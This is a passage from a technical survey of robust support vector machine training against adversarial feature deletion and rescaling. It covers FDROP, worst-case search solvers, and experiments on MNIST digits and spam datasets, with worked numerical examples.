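| 1 for each example | 0, 0.38, 1.88 | 2.26 |
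| 3, shared by all three | 0, 0, 3.23 | 3.23 |

The last two adversaries can move the examples by the same total distance, but the one with separate budgets does less damage because it cannot use the distance wasted on the safest example to move the misclassified one further.

Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative. They use the equivalence to explain why, as Trafalis and Gilbert (2007) observed, ordinary regularised classifiers often outperform robust ones with separate budgets when the disturbance is neutral. Separate budgets suit spam better, because a spammer who rewrites one message is no less able to rewrite the next.

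For kernel SVMs, the equivalence holds with an adversary who moves points in the transformed feature space, a model discussed in "When the worst case cannot be found exactly". An appendix to the paper claimed that, for a common family of kernels, robustness to this adversary was exactly as strong a requirement as robustness to changes in the input. *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi, 2013) disproved that claim with a counterexample. No other result in the original paper depends on the claim.

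*On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extends the analysis to SVMs that predict many related labels together, such as the topics of a set of linked web pages. The adversary can alter the features within an ellipsoid or a polyhedron (a shape with flat faces). In both cases, robust training again reduces to ordinary training with an additional regulariser. This is especially useful here because it avoids adding a search over altered inputs to structured prediction's already hard search over labellings. Ten pages with five possible topics each have almost ten million joint labellings.

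### How much protection an ordinary SVM has

The equivalence might suggest that every SVM already resists manipulation. The standard objective uses ½‖w‖² where the theorem has c‖w‖, but Xu and colleagues note that the two problems have the same solutions once the constant is adjusted. Setting the slopes of both objectives to zero at the same nonzero w gives the conversion:

c = ‖w‖/C

If the weights in the running example came from an SVM trained with C = 1, the budget would be 0.68. This budget covers the whole training set, so with 1,000 messages it averages less than 0.001 per message. It is also too small to cause any hinge loss in the running example, where that would take a move of more than 2.06.

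The classifier may still be hard to fool, since the message lies 3.54 from the boundary. But the theorem alone guarantees very little against a spammer who alters every message. A designer who wants to allow each of m examples to move by r could set c = mr and keep using an ordinary SVM. The objective is then an upper bound on the loss with separate budgets, but the bound can be loose, as the last two rows of the table show.

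The theorem is better at explaining why regularisation helps on new data from the same source. Xu and colleagues treat a test set as a slightly altered copy of the training set. As both sets grow, almost every test example can be paired with a training example that has the same label and lies within any fixed distance of it. Regularisation accounts for the small differences within these pairs. They use this argument to give a new proof that SVMs are consistent, meaning that with enough data and a suitable kernel their error approaches the lowest possible.

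The equivalence also shows what kind of change a regulariser protects against. The usual penalty on the Euclidean length of the weights amounts to assuming that changes are equally likely in every direction. If the adversary's limit is on the largest change to any feature, the matching penalty is the sum of absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to zero. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight, which tends to spread weight across features. The last two penalties have opposite effects, so a poor model of the adversary can lead to the wrong kind of classifier.

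Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs taken under varying background light. The brightness of each pixel may change a lot, but all the pixels change by nearly the same amount. If they all change by exactly the same amount, the change in the score depends only on the sum of the weights, so the penalty becomes c|Σⱼwⱼ|/√d. This penalty is zero when the positive and negative weights cancel out. Allowing small differences between the pixels turns the training problem into an SOCP.

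Their theorem requires a perturbation set that is bounded and symmetric, meaning the adversary can raise any linear score as much as it can lower it. Deleting words fails this condition because it can reduce a word count but never increase it. The possible damage also depends on which words a message contains, so no single penalty on the weights can describe it for every example.

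## Deleting the most useful features

Globerson and Roweis designed a method called FDROP for the kind of change a spammer makes by dropping words. Their adversary knows the weights and may set up to K features of each example to zero, choosing different features for every example. Zeroing a feature removes a word from an email or makes a pixel in an image dark. FDROP trains a linear SVM against the worst such deletion. Finding that deletion is easy, but including it in the training problem makes the problem much larger.

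### The adversary's best move

Setting feature j to zero removes its contribution gⱼ = y wⱼxⱼ from the margin and leaves every other contribution as it was. The adversary therefore does the most damage by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those K contributions, then

worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + s)

The message in the running example has contributions of 1.5, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1.

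| K | Contributions deleted | Worst-case margin | Worst-case hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

After two deletions the message is still correctly classified, but barely, and a third gets it past the filter. A fourth would remove the −0.1 contribution and raise the margin to 0, so an adversary who could choose when to stop would stop at three. In the paper's formulas, the adversary must delete exactly K features. This gives the same result whenever at least K features contribute zero or more, which is usual for email because every absent word contributes zero.

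For fixed weights, then, finding the worst case only requires computing d contributions and picking the K largest. With five deletions from a SpamBase email, this means computing 57 contributions instead of checking 4,187,106 combinations.

### Merging the two problems

A QP solver needs the loss expressed as linear constraints, but the weights vary during training, and the sum of the K largest contributions is not a linear function of them. For each email, FDROP needs only about one constraint per feature, whereas writing a separate constraint for every possible deletion would take millions.

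The first step is to write the adversary's choice as a small optimisation problem. Let aⱼ be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j and 0 otherwise. Then

s = max of Σⱼ gⱼaⱼ over all aⱼ in {0, 1} with Σⱼ aⱼ = K

Problems with whole-number variables are often hard, so Globerson and Roweis let each aⱼ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This relaxation gives the adversary no extra power here, although in general it could. Suppose a solution deletes fractions of some features. Because the fractions add up to a whole number, there are at least two. Shifting deletion from the feature with the smaller contribution to the one with the larger never lowers the total contribution deleted, and repeating this eventually leaves only zeros and ones.

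The LP is still a maximisation inside the learner's minimisation, and it multiplies the unknown aⱼ by the unknown wⱼ. Duality removes both difficulties. The dual of the adversary's LP is

s = min of Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ over all z and v with z + vⱼ ≥ gⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0

Here z acts as a threshold, and vⱼ covers any part of contribution j above it. The adversary's total s is the sum of K contributions, each at most z + vⱼ, so s is at most Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ for any permitted z and v. The two are equal when z lies anywhere between the K-th largest contribution and the next one down, and each vⱼ is as small as permitted. The table shows this for K = 2 in the running example, where s should be 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3.

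| z | Smallest permitted v | 2z + Σⱼ vⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.3, 0.6, 0, 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 |

With z = 0.2 and v = (1.3, 0.6, 0, 0), the dual gives 0.4 + 1.9 = 2.3, so the worst-case margin is 2.4 − 2.3 = 0.1, as before.

Both sides are now minimising, so one solver can choose the weights, z and v together. Each example i gets its own zᵢ and its own list of vᵢⱼ, together with a variable tᵢ for the damage and ξᵢ for the loss:

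minimise over w, b, ξ, t, z and v:  ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every example i and feature j:

- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + tᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0
- tᵢ ≥ Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ
- zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The constraints only require tᵢ to be at least the true damage. A larger tᵢ can only raise the loss, so the minimum is still reached when tᵢ equals the true damage. The resulting convex QP gives exactly the same classifier as the original minimax problem. Its total loss is at least the number of training examples that K deletions can push across the boundary.

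### The size of the program

An ordinary SVM has about n + d variables for n examples with d features. FDROP has on the order of nd, nearly all of them the vᵢⱼ. On the full SpamBase dataset, FDROP has 262,257 vᵢⱼ, while an SVM has about 4,700 variables in total. Each constraint involves at most about d variables, and Globerson and Roweis judged the problem feasible for n and d of around 1,000 because of this sparsity.

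Larger problems quickly become impractical. Interior point methods are a standard way to solve QPs. Each iteration needs memory that grows as (nd)² and time that grows as (nd)³, as Globerson, Roweis and their co-authors note in their later chapter in the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues. Doubling the number of emails would then take four times the memory and eight times as long per iteration. For 4,000 emails with 206,908 features each, nd is about 828 million.

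Text data requires fewer variables. If the adversary may delete fewer than K features, zᵢ cannot be negative, so it already satisfies the constraint for any word absent from an email, and that word needs no vᵢⱼ. The number of variables therefore grows with the number of words the emails actually contain. A faster solver for the same adversary, described in "A search routine inside the solver", avoids these variables.

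### Why kernels do not fit

In FDROP's dual problem, the weights are a combination of partly deleted training examples:

w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ xᵢ ∘ (1 − λᵢ)

The symbol ∘ means feature-by-feature multiplication, and λᵢⱼ is the share of feature j that the adversary deletes from example i. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to K for each example.

Fractions can appear here, even though the adversary gains nothing from them, because several deletions may tie for worst at the solution. Suppose the training set is a single message with four features, all equal to 1, and the classifier has no offset. An ordinary SVM with a large enough C gives each feature a weight of 1/4, and deleting any one lowers the margin from 1 to 0.75. FDROP with K = 1 gives each feature a weight of 1/3, which keeps the margin at 1 after any single deletion. All four deletions are then equally harmful, and the dual solution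 deletes a quarter of each feature.

The inner products in this dual are between partly deleted examples, which change whenever the solver changes λ, so a kernel has no fixed inner products to replace. With a nonlinear kernel, the inner products would depend on λ in a complicated way, and the problem would typically stop being convex.

The simple rule for finding the adversary's best deletions also fails with a curved boundary, because the features no longer contribute separately to the margin. Suppose the product of features 1 and 2 adds 1.5 to the margin and feature 3 adds 1.2 by itself. Deleting feature 1 or feature 2 alone lowers the margin by 1.5, and deleting feature 3 lowers it by 1.2, so an adversary who used the rule to delete two features would choose features 1 and 2. Deleting both still lowers the margin by only 1.5, while deleting features 1 and 3 lowers it by 2.7.

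### The same deletion for every example

FDROP's adversary can delete a different set of K features from each example. An adversary that must delete the same K features from every example, as a dead camera pixel does, is weaker, because FDROP's adversary could also choose the same set every time. But the weaker adversary's best choice is much harder to compute, because each choice affects all the hinge losses at once.

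In this example, the adversary can delete only the words A, B and C from two messages. In message 1, A and B contribute 1.5 each, and the remaining words contribute −0.5 in total. In message 2, C contributes 0.9, and the remaining words contribute 0.4 in total.

| Deleted from both messages | Margin of message 1 | Margin of message 2 | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
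| A | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A and B | −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Deleting C does more damage than deleting any other single word, but the most damaging pair to delete is A and B, even though deleting either one alone does no harm. Ranking words by the damage from deleting each one alone would miss this pair. An adversary who treats each message separately would delete A and B from message 1 and C from message 2, for a total loss of 2.1, and could find these deletions by sorting.

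Letting the deletions take fractional values does not help here. The total loss is a convex function of the deletions, and maximising a convex function is generally hard even when the variables are continuous. FDROP also guards against uniform deletion, but in doing so it guards against many combinations of deletions that a dead pixel could never cause.

### Tests on digits and small spam sets

Globerson and Roweis first tried an artificial task with 20 features. They drew the labels at random from a logistic model with a weight of 5 on the first feature and −2 on each of the others, so any ordinary learner would rely heavily on the first. They trained on intact data, then deleted that feature from test examples with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. The SVM's error rose with the probability, while the error of FDROP with K = 1 stayed roughly constant. Their plot covers error rates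 of about 20% to 30%. The test suits the method very well because it deletes the feature that the method's adversary would most often choose.

The digit experiments used MNIST images of 784 pixels. Globerson and Roweis picked 12 pairs of digits that an SVM confused more than 5% of the time, such as 4 and 9, and trained on 50 images of each digit. They used another 200 images to choose the settings and 300 for testing, and deleted between 0 and 150 pixels from each test image. They repeated the whole procedure on 20 random subsets. Error rates ranged from roughly 10% to 40%, and FDROP's rose more slowly than the SVM's as they deleted more pixels.

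When allowed to delete K = 50 pixels, the simulated adversary removed the strokes that distinguish one digit from the other, so an 8 came to look very much like a 5 and a 9 like a 7. This suggests that 50 chosen deletions are too many for a digit, since a person might no longer give the altered image its original label.

The test deletions were much milder than this because they were random. When Globerson and Roweis deleted 50 random pixels from images of 4s and 7s, FDROP did best with K = 25, and across all the digit pairs the best K was only about 10 to 20. A random deletion often removes a pixel that hardly matters, so training against a few well-chosen deletions can prepare a classifier for many random ones.

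They chose K separately for each pair and each number of deletions, using images with the same number of deleted pixels as the test set. They tuned the SVM's settings on the same images, so the comparison is fair. But a designer who has to choose K before the attack would not have such images. With only unaltered data, the designer would choose the K that best prevents overfitting, which may be too small to stop a spammer. It may even be 0, which gives the ordinary SVM.

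For spam, Globerson and Roweis used SpamBase and a second collection of 5,000 emails with 185 features, taken from one of their own mailboxes. They trained on only 50 emails from each. On SpamBase, FDROP had lower error than the SVM even with no features deleted. They suggest that the data had shifted or the SVM was overfitting. Overfitting seems more likely, since there were only 50 training emails for 57 features. On the second collection, FDROP was better for up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, both methods had an error near 40%, the same as a filter that lets everything through, since that was the proportion of spam in the data.

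### Evidence from larger datasets

The later chapter includes a test closer to real use. The training set was 4,000 emails from one person's inbox, and the test set was 7,500 from three other people's. Globerson, Roweis and their co-authors deleted nothing from the test emails and chose the settings on a separate tuning set. With K = 14, FDROP classified 86.63% of the test emails correctly, against 77.20% for the SVM, so it made about two-fifths fewer errors.

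This is the strongest result for FDROP, because the difference between training and test data was real and not constructed to suit the method. But the result covers only one dataset, and the shift came from differences between people's mail rather than from spammers reacting to a particular filter.

Later comparisons on digits were less favourable. Van der Maaten and colleagues trained FDROP on all 60,000 MNIST images and again deleted test pixels at random. They describe its improvement over an ordinary SVM as "relatively modest". Logistic regression trained by averaging over random deletions had lower error than FDROP at every deletion level they tried. With half the pixels missing, this averaging cut the error of logistic regression by 60%.

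Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines*, repeated the comparison with an SVM trained to minimise an upper bound on the average hinge loss under random deletion. This training reduces to solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. The resulting SVM had lower error than both the ordinary SVM and FDROP once more than 10% of the pixels were missing.

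These results are good evidence for averaging when features fail at random. Averaging trains on the same kind of deletion used in the test, whereas FDROP can only approximate it through the choice of K, and no K does this well at high deletion rates. For example, half of an MNIST image is 392 pixels, and an adversary who could choose which 392 to delete would erase most digits completely.

The results are much weaker evidence of how FDROP performs when an adversary deletes the K most useful features of each test example. FDROP was built to withstand this attack, but none of the experiments measured its error against such an adversary. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) reports lower error than FDROP's on SpamBase and on the digits 4 and 7, but that comparison also used random deletions, to match the original experiments. The paper's own method,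 which also lets some features be worth more than others, is described in "Features of unequal value, deleted or corrupted".

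## A search routine inside the solver

Globerson and Roweis used duality to merge the adversary's problem with the learner's. This approach requires a new derivation for every kind of alteration, and for deletion it produces a very large quadratic program. Teo and colleagues keep the two problems separate. The designer writes a routine that takes an example and the current weights and returns the altered version with the highest loss. A general-purpose solver calls this routine during training and needs no other description of the perturbation set, so the same solver can handle shifted digits and rewritten spam. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014) applies the idea to optimisation under uncertainty in general, and calls the routine a "pessimization oracle".

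### The loss and its slope

Teo and colleagues allow more than two classes. Their classifier gives a score f(x, y) to each pair of an input and a label, and predicts the label with the highest score. If s(x) is the input after alteration s, the loss on an example with true label y is

max over s and y′ of Γ(y, y′)[f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)] + Δ(y, y′, s)

The bracket measures how far label y′ outscores the true label on the altered input. Δ is the loss for predicting y′, and Γ is a non-negative scaling factor. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since an infinite set may have no worst member. In the experiments, Γ is 1, and Δ is 1 for any wrong label and 0 for the right one.

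For two classes, let f(x, y) = y(w·x + b)/2. The wrong label's score minus the true label's score is −y(w·s(x) + b), which is minus the margin. Choosing the wrong label gives 1 − margin and choosing the true label gives 0, so the loss is the worst-case hinge loss.

Because Δ may depend on s, the designer can set a smaller penalty for mistakes on heavily altered inputs, such as badly overexposed photographs. The loss is convex in the weights, by the argument in the opening section, and is never smaller than the largest penalty the adversary can cause. If an alteration leads the classifier to choose a wrong label, that label scores at least as high as the true one, so the bracketed term is not negative and the loss is at least Δ.

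One search gives the solver both the loss and its slope. Ignoring the offset, suppose x* is the worst version of x for weights w, and the loss is positive. The adversary could still choose x* under any other weights v, so the worst-case loss there is at least 1 − y v·x*. This linear function of v equals the loss at v = w and never exceeds it elsewhere. Its slope, −y x*, is therefore a subgradient, which the solver can use as the slope even where the loss has a corner.

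In the running example, an adversary who deletes one feature turns x = (3, 2, 1, 1) into x* = (0, 2, 1, 1), which gives a loss of 0.1. The subgradient is (0, −2, −1, −1). Raising any of the last three weights would lower the loss, but raising the first would have no effect because the adversary has removed that feature.

### Column generation

An adversary who may delete any 5 of 57 features gives the solver over four million constraints for each email. Column generation adds only the constraints that matter. Teo and colleagues adapt it from SVMStruct, a solver for structured prediction:

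1. Start with zero weights and an empty list of altered versions for each example.
2. Take an example and call the routine to find its worst version for the current weights.
3. If this version's loss exceeds the highest loss on the example's list by more than a tolerance ε, add it to the list and retrain the SVM on all the lists.
4. Keep going through the examples until a full pass adds nothing.

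In the retraining, each example incurs the loss of only the worst version on its list, or zero loss if the list is empty.

The table shows the procedure applied to the single message used earlier, which has four features equal to 1. There is no offset, C = 1, and the adversary deletes one feature. The routine breaks ties by choosing the first feature.

| Round | Weights | Deletion found | Margin after it | Hinge loss |
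|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Feature 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Feature 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Feature 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 | Feature 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Any | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the solution that FDROP's quadratic program gives. With a tolerance of 0.15, the solver would have stopped in round 4.

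All four possible deletions ended up on the list here, so the method saved nothing. It saves a great deal when the perturbation set is large. Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, give a bound on the number of additions for n examples:

(C Δ̄² R̄² + n Δ̄)/ε²

Here Δ̄ is the largest possible cost and R̄ is the largest length of a feature vector. The bound does not depend on the number of possible alterations. Teo and colleagues state that the dependence on ε can be improved from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but omit the details.

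Column generation also removes one of the two obstacles to using kernels with feature deletion. Unlike the partly deleted examples in FDROP's dual, an altered example does not change once it is on a list, so the solver can compute its kernel values once and keep them. The other obstacle is that the routine still has to find the worst deletion for a curved boundary.

### One constraint per pass

Retraining can still be slow when thousands of examples each have their own list. For FDROP, the chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues uses a bundle method, which adds a single constraint for the whole training set in each pass. The routine finds the worst deletion for every email, and the solver sums the losses and the subgradients. These sums define a linear function of the weights that equals the total worst-case loss at the current weights and never exceeds it elsewhere.

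After t passes there are t such functions. The solver replaces the true loss with the highest of them (or zero, if all are negative), adds the regulariser, and minimises the sum to get the next weights. This minimisation is a quadratic program with about t constraints. Its minimum is a lower bound on the best possible objective, and the true objective at any trial weights is an upper bound, so the solver can stop once the two bounds are within ε.

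The number of passes needed to reach that point is proportional to 1/ε, and in practice is a few hundred at most. The time and memory for each pass grow in proportion to nd, far more slowly than with an interior point method, which made the chapter's large spam test feasible. In *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, Joachims, Finley and Yu use a similar reformulation and show that training time grows linearly with the number of examples.

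### Subgradient steps

The second algorithm in Teo and colleagues updates the weights after every search. It adapts Pegasos, a method that trains an SVM on one example at a time. The objective is now the mean loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², and step t works as follows:

1. Take the next example and call the routine to find its worst version x* for the current weights.
2. Multiply the weights by 1 − 1/t.
3. If the loss on x* was positive, add y x*/(λt) to the weights.
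4. If the weight vector is now longer than √(2/λ), scale it back to that length.

The limit in step 4 does not exclude the best weights. Zero weights have a mean hinge loss of 1, so the best weights cannot have a penalty above 1.

Suppose the message in the running example comes up at step 100 with λ = 0.1, and the adversary may delete one feature. The step changes the weights from (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1) to about (0.495, 0.596, 0.298, 0.001). The largest contribution to the margin stays at about 1.5, but the others grow, so the margin after the worst deletion rises from 0.9 to 1.49.

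Over T steps, the average objective exceeds that of the best fixed classifier by at most R²(1 + log T)/(2λT), where R bounds the length of the subgradients. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes about twice as many steps.

| Method | Calls to the routine | Work between calls | Effort to reach accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column generation | One per example per pass | Retraining after each addition | Up to 1/ε² additions, improvable to 1/ε |
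| Bundle method | One per example per pass | One small QP per pass | About 1/ε passes |
| Subgradient steps | One per step | One update of the weights | About 1/ε steps, with a logarithmic factor |

In theory, the subgradient method looks best because its steps do not require a pass over the data. Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues (2012), in *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs*, explain that practitioners still find such methods frustrating because the results depend heavily on the step sizes and it is hard to tell when to stop. Their alternative also makes one call to the search routine per step, but it has a formula for the best step size and can compute a bound on the remaining error. They tested it on structured prediction, and it should carry over to altered inputs, since Teo and colleagues' problem has the same form if an alteration and a label are treated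 as a single structured label.

The routine has to be fast, whichever solver the designer picks. A bundle method that makes 250 passes over 4,000 emails calls the routine a million times. If each search took a second, the searches alone would take more than eleven days.

### Earlier methods as special cases

Several methods from the preceding sections fit this scheme once the designer writes the right routine.

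| Perturbation set | Original training method | What the routine does |
|---|---|---|
| A list of altered copies | SVM on an enlarged training set | Score every copy and return the one with the highest loss |
| Ellipsoid with centre x̄ | Second-order cone program | Return x̄ − yγΣw/‖Σ^(1/2)w‖ |
| Quadratic path | Semidefinite program | Compare the endpoints and the turning point |
| Up to K deletions | QP with about nd variables | Delete the K largest positive contributions |

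For ellipsoids, paths and deletions, the new method minimises the same objective as the original but does not need the specialised program. Teo and colleagues expected it to be considerably faster than a semidefinite solver on paths, but they did not time the two against each other.

Training on virtual samples resembles the new method less closely, because it minimises the sum of the copies' losses, while the new method minimises the largest. Teo and colleagues also object that when designers copy only the support vectors, as DeCoste and Schölkopf did, it is unclear what objective the procedure optimises. Column generation minimises a definite objective and finds the necessary copies as it runs.

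### Rescaling word counts

Spammers add harmless words as well as dropping suspicious ones. Teo and colleagues model both with an adversary called FSCALE, which can multiply up to K of an email's word counts by factors between l and u, where l ≤ 1 ≤ u. Setting l = 0 and u = 1 gives the deletion adversary.

Scaling a count scales its contribution to the margin by the same factor. The adversary therefore shrinks positive contributions and enlarges negative ones as far as possible. In the running example, with l = 0.5 and u = 8, the options are as follows.

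| Contribution | Best factor | New contribution | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 8 | −0.8 | 0.7 |

With K = 2, the adversary halves the first contribution and multiplies the last by 8. The margin falls from 2.4 to 0.95, giving a hinge loss of 0.05. Deleting two features would have lowered the margin to 0.1, so FSCALE is the milder adversary for this message with these limits.

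The routine first sorts the contributions. Then, K times, it checks whether enlarging the lowest remaining contribution or shrinking the highest would do more damage, and makes the more damaging change. Unlike many greedy searches, this one always finds the best combination, because altering one word does not change the damage from altering another. Sorting dominates the running time, which is O(d log d).

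FSCALE covers only part of what spammers do when they add words. It can turn one occurrence of "meeting" into eight, but it cannot add the word to an email that lacks it, because any multiple of zero is zero.

### Tests on digits and spam

Teo and colleagues compared worst-case search with virtual samples on MNIST. They used 20 alterations: twelve shifts by one or two pixels, two rotations by 10 degrees, two changes of scale and four shears. The training sets had 10 to 50 images of each digit, and testing was on the standard test set. They trained one SVM on only the original images, one on the originals and every altered copy, and one by column generation with the worst-case loss. All three used the same type of kernel.

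Both SVMs that used the alterations had clearly lower error than the ordinary one. Worst-case search matched the gains of virtual samples with roughly half as many support vectors, so its classifier needs about half as many kernel evaluations for each new image. The smaller number makes sense, because an altered copy can become a support vector only if it was the worst version of its image at some point in training. With 50 original images per digit, the SVM with virtual samples had to train on 10,500 images.

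This result supports worst-case search as a more compact way to use known alterations. It is weak evidence about adversaries, because nobody altered the test images to fool the classifiers. With only 20 alterations, the routine could try every one, so the test did not show how well the method works when the search is difficult.

For spam, Teo and colleagues used emails from a 2006 competition run by the ECML machine-learning conference. The training and test messages came from different people's inboxes. The later chapter tested FDROP on the same emails.

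| Training loss | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | K | l | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75% | 83.63% | – | – | – |
| Worst-case deletion | 81.73% | 87.79% | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case FSCALE | 83.71% | 89.14% | 10 | 0.5 | 8 |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a classifier scores a random spam message above a random legitimate one. FSCALE made about a third fewer errors than the ordinary SVM. Statistical tests gave very strong evidence that both robust methods beat the hinge loss (p below 10⁻³²), but the reported tests did not compare the two robust methods with each other.

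FSCALE beat deletion by about two percentage points, or roughly 150 of the 7,500 test emails, but FSCALE had two more settings to tune. Preparing the data differently mattered more. The later chapter recorded only whether each word was present and scaled every email to the same length. Deletion then reached the 86.63% reported earlier, almost five points higher.

### How arbitrary the alterations can be

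Teo and colleagues say that their method handles "arbitrary invariances", provided that the user supplies an efficient procedure for the alterations. This requirement is demanding because the theory behind the solvers assumes that the routine returns the worst version every time, and training is practical only if the routine is fast. Sorting contributions and trying 20 copies of a digit both meet these conditions.

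Slightly different problems have no such shortcut. The one for rotations on a quadratic path, for instance, relies on a linear classifier. With a Gaussian kernel, the score can rise and fall several times as the image turns. The designer can try a grid of angles, but the worst angle may lie between two of them. If the image may also shift, stretch and shear by any amount, a fine grid soon has too many points to check.

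*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows that this dependence on the search extends beyond one algorithm. It studies linear classifiers on data that some linear classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. The weights that achieve this form a convex set. To find such weights, the learner tries a candidate and passes it to a routine, which either confirms that it withstands every alteration or returns an altered example that it misclassifies. Each returned example rules out all weights on one side of a plane through the current candidate. Training runs in polynomial time if the routine does.

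They also prove that, conversely, any efficient method for computing whether an adversary can fool a given linear classifier yields an efficient separation oracle for the perturbation set, at least an approximate one. A separation oracle is a routine that either confirms that a point belongs to a set or returns a plane that separates the point from the set. If no efficient oracle exists, even an approximate one, a better training algorithm will not help, because even checking a trained classifier is hard.

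An irregular set can still be easy to search. Montasser and colleagues note that, for a linear classifier, adding all weighted averages of the set's members does not help the adversary, so only the set's outer shape matters. With a kernel, the shape of the transformed set matters instead, and it may be complicated even when the original set is a ball.

### Replacing the search with a penalty

Later work on kernel methods treated the need for a search as the main weakness of the approach. Zhang, Lee and Teh, in *Learning with Invariance via Linear Functionals on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, object that "tractable oracles are often unavailable". Ma, Ganapathiraman and Zhang (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations with Kernel Warping*, say that worst-case search often did better than virtual samples, but that the need for such an oracle significantly limited its use.

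Zhang and colleagues avoid the search by penalising how fast the score changes as an alteration begins. Let f be the score function and let L(f) be the rate at which the score changes when an image starts to rotate. Doubling f doubles L(f), and the rates for two score functions add up, so L is a linear functional, meaning a linear rule that turns a function into a number. It is bounded if |L(f)| is never more than a fixed multiple of the size of f. Training then solves

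minimise over f:  ½‖f‖² + λ Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ν Σₖ penalty(Lₖ(f))

with one Lₖ for each example and direction of change. This is a convex problem with no inner maximum. By a standard theorem, every bounded linear functional is an inner product with some fixed function zₖ. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that the best f is a finite combination of the functions zₖ and the kernel functions at the training examples. They show that the rates of change for shifts, rotations and changes of scale are all bounded for the common polynomial and Gaussian kernels.

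In tests on four pairs of MNIST digits, with 50 training images of one digit and 10 of the other, the method generally had lower error than an SVM with virtual samples. The tests did not include worst-case search.

The method is convenient, but it no longer trains against an adversary. As one word count scales up, a linear classifier's score changes at a rate equal to that word's contribution, wⱼxⱼ. Squaring these rates and summing them gives the penalty Σⱼ(wⱼxⱼ)², which has the same form as the variance under random deletion in "Training on noisy copies of the data". In the running example the penalty is 2.94, and four equal contributions of 0.6 would lower it to 1.44 with the same margin. The penalty encourages the classifier to spread its weight, but it applies equally to messages far from the boundary, where a worst-case hinge loss would be zero.

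When the boundary is curved, a rate of change also describes only small alterations accurately. The 2019 version builds the penalties into the kernel itself, so it has to use squared penalties. Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space*, point out that with many possible alterations the largest violation is often more meaningful than the sum, and that squared penalties cannot represent it. Their extension allows a maximum, but evaluating the classifier then requires solving another optimisation problem, and training it directly may no longer be a convex problem.

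### What remains true when the search is approximate

If the exact search is too slow, the designer can use an approximate one. Finley and Joachims analysed two kinds of approximation for column generation. They studied searches over structured labels, but their main arguments also apply to searches over altered inputs.

A search may consider only part of the perturbation set. In the FSCALE example, suppose the routine tries shrinking words but never enlarging them. With two changes it lowers the margin to 1.25 and finds no hinge loss, although the true worst margin is 0.95. Training still stops within the same maximum number of additions, because the proof of that bound does not depend on how good the search is. But the resulting classifier may be vulnerable to the alterations the search missed.

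If the search always finds at least a fraction ρ of the highest loss, the size of the error is bounded. With ρ = 0.8, for example, a reported loss of 0.4 means the true worst loss is at most 0.5. More generally, the solver's objective is a lower bound on the best possible objective, and dividing the reported losses by ρ gives an upper bound. The interval between them narrows as ρ approaches 1. The routine that only shrinks words has no such guarantee, since it reported a loss of zero when the true loss was positive.

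A search may instead consider a larger set of alterations than the adversary really has. If the routine ignores the limit of two words and alters all four, it lowers the margin to 0.45 and reports a loss of 0.55 rather than 0.05. Training then overestimates the possible loss, but the final losses still cover every alteration in the true set, to within ε. Some enlargements, such as the fractional deletions in FDROP, do no harm. In experiments on six datasets where each item could have several labels, Finley and Joachims found that training with enlarged sets was more reliable than training with greedy or other incomplete searches.

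Small errors in the search matter less. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues prove that their method converges at the same rate when the search is slightly inaccurate. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) describes a stopping rule that allows for the inaccuracy. If the designer wants no violation above 0.1 and the search always finds a violation within 0.02 of the largest, the solver can stop once the search finds nothing above 0.08.

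Such a rule requires a known limit on the search's error, and heuristics for rewriting text or distorting images rarely have one. "When the worst case cannot be found exactly" describes methods that use bounds and approximations for these cases.

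## Features of unequal value, deleted or corrupted
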